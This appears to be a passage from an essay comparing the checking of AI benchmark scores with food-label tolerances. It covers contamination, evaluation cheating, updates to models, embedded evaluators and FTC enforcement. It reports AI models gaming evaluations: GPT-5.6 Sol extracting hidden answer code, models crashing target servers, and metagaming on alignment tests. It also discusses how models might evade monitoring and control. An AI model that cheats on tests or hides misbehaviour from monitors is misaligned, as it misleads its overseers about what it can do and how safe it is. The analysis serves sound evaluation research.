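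New questions avoid these problems but change what is being compared. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the problems withheld from OpenAI and 52% on the others, which suggests contamination. On Tier 4, it did better on the withheld problems, scoring 55% compared with 25% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and many of the problems still contained errors. A checker who treated the withheld problems as a repeat of the same test would have reached opposite conclusions for Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4.

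Suppose a developer declares 80% on 200 public questions and a checker writes 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.04, or 4 points

A drop of up to 7.8 points could therefore be chance, and a larger one could mean that the new questions are harder. To tell these explanations apart, the checker can run several models on both sets, including older ones trained before the public questions appeared. If every model drops by about 8 points, the new set is harder. If one drops by 20 points while the older models drop by 8, that model probably had an advantage on the public set.

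Small sets of new questions can lead to hasty conclusions. In June 2026, the week Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* on ten new research problems from a project called First Proof. The best model got "six or seven" basically right. A model with a true success rate of 88% would solve seven or fewer out of ten about 11% of the time, but six or fewer only 2% of the time. Whether the result looks like bad luck therefore depends on one debatable answer. The two tests also contain different kinds of problems, which makes their scores harder to compare.

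Questions that nobody can answer yet are the most secure. Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. There is no solution to leak and no answer key to get wrong, although someone could mistranslate a problem into Lean. Each problem is usable only until someone publishes a solution, and few fields outside mathematics have anything similar.

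### Scoring without doing the task

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

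| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It instead used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge Sol's ability, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

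No way of counting cheating is right. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 75% if it counts as success. Leaving out the 15 tasks gives 60 out of 85, or 71%. The model might have solved some of the 15 honestly, so its real ability is between 60% and 75%, and only a new test without the loophole can narrow the range. METR's range was much wider because leaving out the cheating removed all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

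NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines cheating more broadly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. On this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

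CAISI searched its old test records for both kinds of cheating. It found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of records for the security benchmark Cybench and in a similar share for SWE-bench Verified. The share was 4.8% on CVE-Bench, an internal security benchmark, because models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Cheating this rare is easy to miss. If it occurs in 0.3% of records, someone who reads 100 of them has a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to help review the records.

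A tolerance of about 3 points is wide enough to cover cheating in 0.3% of tasks, but not in 4.8%. A developer could declare its score twice, once with cheating counted as failure and once as success. The choice hardly matters if the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, but if they differ by more, neither should be accepted until the developer has closed the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. The developer would also need to declare the exact prompts and task instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

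Food producers can cheat on laboratory tests. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers added the chemical melamine to diluted milk because the usual protein test measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a standard factor of 6.25 to estimate protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so one gram counts as about four grams of protein. Laboratories responded by testing for melamine itself. Reviewing a model's test records is a similar remedy, since it checks for cheating directly instead of relying only on the score.

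A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI says that tests that show metagaming can be treated much like contaminated ones. Sol metagamed more often than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment-related tests, particularly on impossible coding tasks.

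OpenAI measured metagaming by having another model read Sol's written reasoning, so the method misses anything Sol did not write down. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because their better safety scores might mean they had learned to avoid detection.

The best remedy so far is to make tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and counts the unacceptable replies. It found almost no metagaming in these simulations. To check their accuracy, it compared simulated results for GPT-5.5 with that model's real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting completed work.

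For about half of the misaligned behaviours, the simulation's error alone would be at least as large as the 1.5-fold margin in the rule suggested earlier. OpenAI cancels part of this error by comparing one simulation with another. That works for showing whether a new model is better or worse than the last, but less well for checking a declared rate.

### Updates after the declaration

Vitamins break down at a fairly predictable rate, so producers can keep a food within the EU tolerance for its whole shelf life. A stored model does not change on its own, but its developer can replace it at any time.

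OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update on 6 August, describes two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT got the new version, while the coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. For paying ChatGPT users, the new Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had already updated in May and June. The table shows how often each version gave a disallowed answer to deliberately difficult prompts, before any safeguards outside the model were applied.

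| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Sexual content | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-harm | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Anyone who checked the launch figure for sexual content after the May update would have found a rate 15 points lower. In August the rate was almost three times its June level, although OpenAI also filters such content outside the model. OpenAI found the August increases for gore and sexual content statistically significant. The changes for hate are probably noise. All the published hate scores would fit a set of only 57 conversations, and if the set was that size, the rise from 0% to 3.5% came from two answers.

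No reasonable tolerance would cover a change as large as the one in sexual content, and it should not have to. A food company that changes a recipe prints a new label, and OpenAI did issue a new card. But both versions have the same name, so a customer who knows only the name can't tell which score applies. On HealthBench Professional, "GPT-5.6 Sol" scored 60.5 in the June card and 54.0 in the August one. The August version may be worse at this task, or OpenAI may have tested it with less reasoning effort, as it did for the safety tests in that card.

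Scores can also change even if the model stays the same. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, requests kept failing, and Epoch AI had to mark 21 of 290 answers as wrong. It had recorded similar problems with another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not recur in a later rerun. Other changes in how a model is run matter less. Splitting a model differently across several processors has a small but measurable effect, according to Epoch AI, and a tolerance can allow for that.

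A developer should make a new declaration when it changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), default reasoning effort or built-in instructions, or the safeguards and fallback models that affect its answers. For new hardware or serving software, a quick retest on a fixed set of questions should be enough.

The retest should compare the result with the declared value, not with the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each lower the score by one point could all pass, even though the total drop is five points. Each version also needs a visible date or code, like the lot code on a can, so that a checker knows which model the declaration covers.

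GPT-5.5 Instant had two updates and a replacement within a few months, so repeating every test after each change would be expensive. A developer could run a short test after each update and repeat in full only the benchmarks whose scores had changed. For dangerous capabilities, it should also retest when someone finds a much better harness, because the declared maximum may then be too low even though the model is the same.

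## Who could draw the sample and run the test

A food inspector can buy the same packet of biscuits as any other customer, and the manufacturer doesn't choose which one. Someone testing an AI model usually depends on the developer for access. The table shows the main ways to get access to a model and what each leaves unchecked.

| Route | What a checker can verify | What a checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
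| Public interface | The score a customer would get that day | A special version for known testers; abilities hidden by safeguards |
| Downloaded weights | The score of one exact, unchanging file | Differences between the file and the hosted product |
| Version supplied by the developer | The score before launch, with or without safeguards | Changes between that version and the one on sale |
| Access inside the company | How the developer arrived at its figure | Anything the company withholds |

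Testing a model through its public interface is the closest equivalent to buying food in a shop. The checker pays the normal price and gets the model with its normal safeguards, so a low score on a dangerous task may show only that the safeguards worked. The developer can also see which account each request comes from, so it could send a known tester's requests to a better model, whereas a biscuit maker can't swap the biscuits after learning who bought them. Testers can guard against this by using accounts that don't identify them, as the founders of Artificial Analysis told the podcast Latent Space they do.

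If a developer publishes a model's weights, a checker can keep the file and test it again years later, much as an English food officer keeps part of each sample for a referee. But most customers use a hosted copy, and hosts use different settings.

Testing a model before launch requires the developer's help. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the company said assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates. A launch candidate should be close to the finished product, but testers have to take the developer's word that customers will get the same model. They can check this after launch by repeating part of the test through the public interface. If the two sets of scores differ by no more than the usual noise between runs, any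 change to the model had little effect on that test.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows why this second test matters. Meta advertised a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. An experimental chat version had earned that score. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

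Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version, according to Forlini. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. His remark is significant because of his senior position, but it does not establish which scores were affected or by how much. Meta's launch announcement said that the LMArena score came from an experimental version, so part of the dispute is whether such a note is enough disclosure.

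The problem probably did not affect every score equally. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond result for Maverick was close enough to Meta's that a checker who tested only that benchmark would have found nothing wrong.

### Organisations that run the benchmarks themselves

The ARC Prize Foundation has the most formal rules. It set up its ARC Prize Verified programme because companies were announcing ARC-AGI scores obtained with different tasks and prompts. A score counts as verified only if the foundation has measured it on hidden tasks.

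ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires model providers to agree not to retain any data from the test. The foundation still calls its main test set "semi-private", because it has to send the tasks to the providers' servers and some may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It must publish results for a new model within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors cannot delay them.

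AI companies are among the foundation's donors, and five of them sponsored ARC-AGI-3's development. The policy bars donors from influencing the tests. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a company, such as shares or a possible job, and stay out of decisions about testing it. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not each result. Because the foundation publishes its testing code and replays of the games, outsiders have a fair chance of noticing biased scoring. Bias in the choice of models would be harder to detect, since the foundation selects them at its discretion and generally requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month.

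The foundation also applies a kind of tolerance to systems that outsiders submit for verification. It accepts a result only if the system's scores on the public and hidden tasks are close enough. The permitted difference is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets differ more in difficulty. A system that scores 60% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games could therefore score anything from 45% to 75% on the hidden ones and pass. This check would expose a system built around the public games, but not a modest exaggeration. The foundation expects higher scores on the hidden games because they are easier, so a drop of 14 points would be much more suspicious than a rise of 14, but both would pass because the limit is the same in each direction.

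Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that are already on sale, using their own harnesses. Like ARC Prize, they publish their own scores and rarely judge whether a developer's figure was right, though Epoch did so in its comparison of GPQA Diamond scores. Readers can compare the figures themselves, but must then work out whether a difference comes from the model, the harness or chance.

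Government institutes have better access to models, but they use it mainly to test for security risks. The American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that let it test major models before and after release. It and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly design their own tests, for example of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. They don't routinely rerun the benchmarks that developers report on launch pages, so no public body checks AI scores the way the FDA checks food labels.

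### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR. It wants evaluators to publish conclusions based on evidence that Anthropic considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release.

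*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

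Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's institute.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. This objection is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the people it assesses, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties matter less for a benchmark score than for a judgment of a company's overall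 safety, because someone without them can repeat the test.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table shows what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
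| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high grade without doing the task as intended) | Six weeks; no fee; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

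Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can see the unedited reasoning of a few models, transcripts from past tests and some unpublished evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

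Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction from Apollo's announcement. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

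EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its AI safety pilot so much that it might not produce a definite finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

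### What inside access adds to a score check

None of these assessments is mainly meant to repeat published benchmark scores. METR's earlier work with developers was similarly broad. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, and published an updated review after the company planned changes to its report.

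Transluce's pilot comes closest to a check on safety scores, because it examines whether OpenAI's tests measure the right behaviour. That is useful, but the reported result of a good test can still be wrong.

In one case, however, METR compared a public figure with the data behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

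Anthropic's statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it made a very uncertain difference sound definite. A food company creates a similar problem when it declares a value at the edge of the tolerance band. Only someone with the private report could have noticed the problem in Anthropic's statement, and readers now have to trust METR's calculation because they cannot see the evidence.

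An evaluator inside a company could also find out how many times the developer ran a benchmark before choosing a score to publish. Outside comparisons like Epoch's can't reveal such selective reporting, but the company's logs would show every run if the company kept them and shared them with the evaluator.

Embedded access can also delay bad news. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but it would let a developer quietly correct a false score before the checker reported it. The checker should therefore publish both the old score and the new one.

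### How many claims can outsiders check?

Two studies from 2026 examined whether developers publish enough information for anyone to check their claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers on six aspects of reproducibility. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were that the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or outsiders couldn't access what they would need to repeat it.

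Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of independent claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A different rubric could also give a different result. A claim can fail the strict "directly verifiable" standard because it omits one setting that the developer would supply on request.

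In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford University's benchmark project. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

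| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst, although the public needs evidence for them most. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims that were well supported. That is almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 412 independent claims, but the claims came from only 92 documents, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The range also doesn't account for disagreement between readers about how to rate the same claim.

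The two percentages measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check a claim using only the published information, and Mahule asked how well the documents supported the claim. A model card could support a claim with a detailed table that nobody outside the company can reproduce. Neither study tested whether the claims were true, so many of the other 79% in Chaudhury's sample may be accurate.

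Some old scores may be impossible to check even with the developer's cooperation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit that looked for 15 kinds of failure in each of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The auditors could not always measure how much a failure changed the scores, in some cases because nobody could reconstruct the original settings. A regulator that wants to check scores later would have to make developers save those settings at the time of the test.

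### When the checker makes the mistake

Checkers write software too, and it can contain errors that nobody sees in the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran on two small open models. They changed the wording of questions to see whether scores moved only when they should. Several faults had already produced believable numbers before the researchers noticed them:

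- On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, one model scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the score showed an almost total preference for stereotypes.
- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the software could read only 44% of one model's answers. It counted the other 56% as wrong.
- One type of change to the questions never reached the scoring software for two of the benchmarks. The model saw the original questions every time, so its score could not have moved.
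- On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, the software looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Often neither was there, and it fell back on the more common answer. The researchers had introduced this fault while repairing another one.

The first mistake reversed the meaning of the result. A second checker using the same software would only have repeated the mistake, as with FrontierMath's wrong answers.

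Li and colleagues put each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark through six checks. None could have qualified as confirmed evidence, because two of the checks existed only as proposals. Their study covers two models and one team's code, so it can't show how common such mistakes are, only that they can remain in an audit whose figures look normal. The researchers want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including how it affected the reported numbers, whether it arose during a repair, and which test now guards against it.

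Readers also need to know who did the audit and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format for reporting this. They also scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations, giving each report 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Topic | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
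| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 |
| Whether anyone reviewed it | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only what the reports disclose, so a badly run evaluation could score well. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and practice may have improved since. Transluce, for example, has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators.

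### Who checks the checker

Food laboratories prove their competence by measuring samples whose contents are known. AI testers could do the same with an open model. An organiser would fix the model file, questions and settings, run the test many times, and publish the average score and its spread. Every testing organisation would then have to reproduce that score before it checked a developer's figure. This would catch software that misreads the model's answers or a wrong reasoning setting, but only if the organiser's own software was correct, so at least two teams should write that software independently.

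Disputes over scores would still arise, and they would need a referee independent of both sides, as the Government Chemist is in English food cases. Transluce's pilot instead handles disagreements over access or redactions within OpenAI, where they go to the company's contact person, then to its executives and the board committee.

The referee would also need the equivalent of a stored sample: the exact model version, the questions, both harnesses and all the answers from both tests. Suppose a developer declares 90% and a checker finds 83%. The referee could first regrade both sets of stored answers with the same grader, since this takes the fewest resources. If the scores become 89% and 84%, differences in grading account for 2 of the 7 points.

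For the other 5, the referee would run the stored version and the version on sale with both harnesses, which makes four tests:

| | Developer's harness | Checker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored version | 89% | 84% |
| Version on sale | 89% | 84% |

In this invented example, the harness explains the rest of the gap, and the two versions perform equally. If the developer declared its harness, its score is right and the checker ran a different test. If the bottom row had shown 84% and 79%, the developer would have been selling a weaker model than the one it tested. The referee would have to repeat each test often enough to rule out noise. Developers may refuse to hand over their weights, but they could keep the stored version on their own servers and give the referee access. A digital fingerprint of the file, published at launch, would show that nobody had replaced it.

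### Audits of computer speed

The computer industry already audits some of its benchmark results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies test their own systems and submit the results with their code. Before publication, the companies in each round review one another's submissions, so each submission is checked by competitors with the expertise to find mistakes.

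The rules for MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast systems run finished models, also provide for up to two audits per round. MLCommons picks one submission at random, and the review committee may choose another. Audits cover only products that customers can already get, and only in the division where everyone must run an equivalent model. The committee appoints an auditor without a conflict of interest. The audited company must prove that it followed the rules, if necessary by giving the auditor its software and access to the machine under a confidentiality agreement.

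The random draw first selects a company and then one of its systems. In a round with 25 companies, each has a 4% chance of being drawn, whether it submitted one system or fifty. This keeps companies with many entries from dominating the draw, but if a company submits fifty systems, each has less than a 0.1% chance of being selected. A company's 4% chance per round is still far higher than the average American food label's chance of being checked in a year.

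AI developers would not let competitors inspect their weights, but they could let them review the harness, prompts, grading and a sample of answers. MLPerf's rule about available products would have excluded the experimental version of Llama 4. MLPerf also prescribes the task, the required accuracy and the software that sends the requests. That advantage would be harder to copy, because AI developers choose their own benchmarks and often their own harnesses. Participation in MLPerf is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away.

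### Paying for the tests and choosing the figures

The cost of a check depends mostly on the benchmark. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would cost about $317 at 10 cents an answer. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 at retail prices. ARC Prize offers up to $2,500 towards the cost of each new high score it verifies from outside submissions, which is less than the cost of any one of those twelve runs.

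Work inside companies mainly takes staff time. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR reported in August 2026 that it had received funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. Charities can evidently finance a serious evaluator. But they can change their priorities, and a permanent checking system needs steadier income.

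If each developer hired its own checker, the checker would have a reason to be lenient. To address this risk, ARC Prize discloses donations and METR refuses them. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but lets the company pay for computing. For routine score checks, developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and an independent body, rather than the developers, could assign the checkers.

A fairly small random sample would give a useful estimate of how accurate published scores are. Baack and colleagues counted 139 model releases in 2025. If each came with 20 scores, there would be 2,780 in total. Suppose a checker draws 60 of them at random and counts a score as wrong only if it fails two independent tests, each of which catches a wrong score 80% of the time. If none of the 60 fails both tests, the checker can be 95% confident that at most about 8% of all the scores are wrong. The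 sample would have to include scores on private benchmarks, because otherwise developers could avoid checks by inventing their own benchmarks. Developers would therefore have to give the checker access to the tasks.

To find the worst errors, a checker should also pick figures that look doubtful or matter most, such as a score that changed after publication, one that outside testers could not reproduce, or a dangerous-capability score just below the level that would trigger restrictions. The two groups of results need separate reports. If a third of the figures picked this way were wrong, that would not show how common errors are in AI scores generally, just as the FDA's 24% failure rate did not show how common they were on American food labels.

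## What follows when a stated AI score is wrong

An American food is misbranded if its label is wrong by more than a numerical limit, but no law sets such a limit for AI scores. Authorities have instead relied on general rules against misleading advertising. The clearest case was against a small company that overstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text.

### The Workado case

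Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, ran an "AI Content Detector" that coloured each sentence by how likely AI was to have written it. From September 2023 to August 2024 it sold unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

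According to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, Workado had neither trained nor tested the detector. It used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published its results on several kinds of text.

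| Students' test | Result |
|---|---|
| Academic text, overall accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic text, overall accuracy (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text written by AI, share detected | 53.2% |

Workado advertised a 1.7% error rate for its detector to customers who mostly submitted marketing copy. The dispute was about test conditions, because the figure was a real result on academic text and a checker who repeated that test would have confirmed it. On non-academic text, the detector was wrong at least 25.5% of the time, 15 times the advertised rate, and would have failed under any sensible tolerance.

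The FTC simplified the evidence in its April 2025 press release, reporting that independent testing had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content. The tests were independent of Workado, but they were the students' own. The 53.2% also covers only AI-written text, not human writing. If the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, since (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5.

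An official compared the product to a coin toss, but the product wrongly flags 4% of human writers, while a coin toss would flag half. The comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether anyone will notice that AI wrote an advertisement, but not for a student who wrote an essay without help, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough for both.

The complaint cites no tests by the FTC itself. The agency didn't need any, because it charged that the claim was either false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for the claim when advertising it. Even if a later test had found 98% accuracy on marketing copy, Workado would still have advertised the figure without evidence.

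### What the order requires

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, normally lasts 20 years and covers any product the company sells to detect AI-made content. Whenever Workado makes or repeats a claim about how well such a product works, it must already have "competent and reliable evidence", meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. The order sets no numerical tolerance for the difference between an advertised accuracy and the test result.

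It is much more specific about records. Workado must keep:

- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each type of text
- any steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected use
- the statistical analyses, including preliminary ones
- any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customers' complaints.

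Similar duties would help anyone checking benchmark scores. A developer that ran a test five times and published the best result would have to keep the other four results, and a developer that tested on academic text would have to explain why that suited its customers. The order also allows the FTC to pose as a customer to monitor Workado, but sets no schedule of tests.

Two advocacy groups, the privacy campaigner EPIC (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to go further and make Workado submit to independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the duty to hold evidence was enough and that such evidence could include independent tests.

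The public may not see any of this evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to a provision on public statements but doesn't contain one. The April press release did not list the duty either, so the analysis may describe an earlier draft of the order.

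The order required no fine or refunds, but Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Each violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado's website had stopped making the claims by about June 2024, 14 months before the order became final. OpenAI updated or replaced GPT-5.5 Instant three times in much less than 14 months, so a similar case about a current model could easily end after the model was gone.

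### A hallucination rate in Texas

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records. According to National Law Review, the attorney general alleged that Pieces had advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. To support that rate with 95% confidence by counting errors, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours. The result would also depend on which errors counted as severe.

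The settlement doesn't establish that Pieces' stated hallucination rate was wrong. The company told HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and had stated the rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. Pieces paid no penalty, though Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

The Texas settlement with Pieces mainly requires disclosure. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, if Pieces uses a metric or benchmark in its marketing, it must either clearly state what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor. Customers therefore get information about the method that stays in the company's files under the Workado order. The equivalent for a benchmark score would be publishing the test conditions beside it.

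### Whether a wrong benchmark score breaks the law

The table applies current and forthcoming laws to two hypothetical errors. In one, a developer's launch page overstates its model's mathematics score. In the other, the developer understates how well the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

| Law | Overstated mathematics score | Understated weapons score |
|---|---|---|
| US law on deceptive practices | Yes, if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, or lacks evidence | Possibly, on the same conditions |
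| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if it is in such a system's instructions | Same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not by itself | Possibly, if the developer gave it to the regulator or tested too poorly |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, if material, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | Probably, on similar conditions |

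The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a declared value. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A 2026 amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A provider that states a wrong figure would probably breach the Act, for which the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

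Article 15 sets no tolerance and names no test method. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a provider and an inspector may disagree about a system's accuracy, as two laboratories can disagree about how much fibre a food contains.

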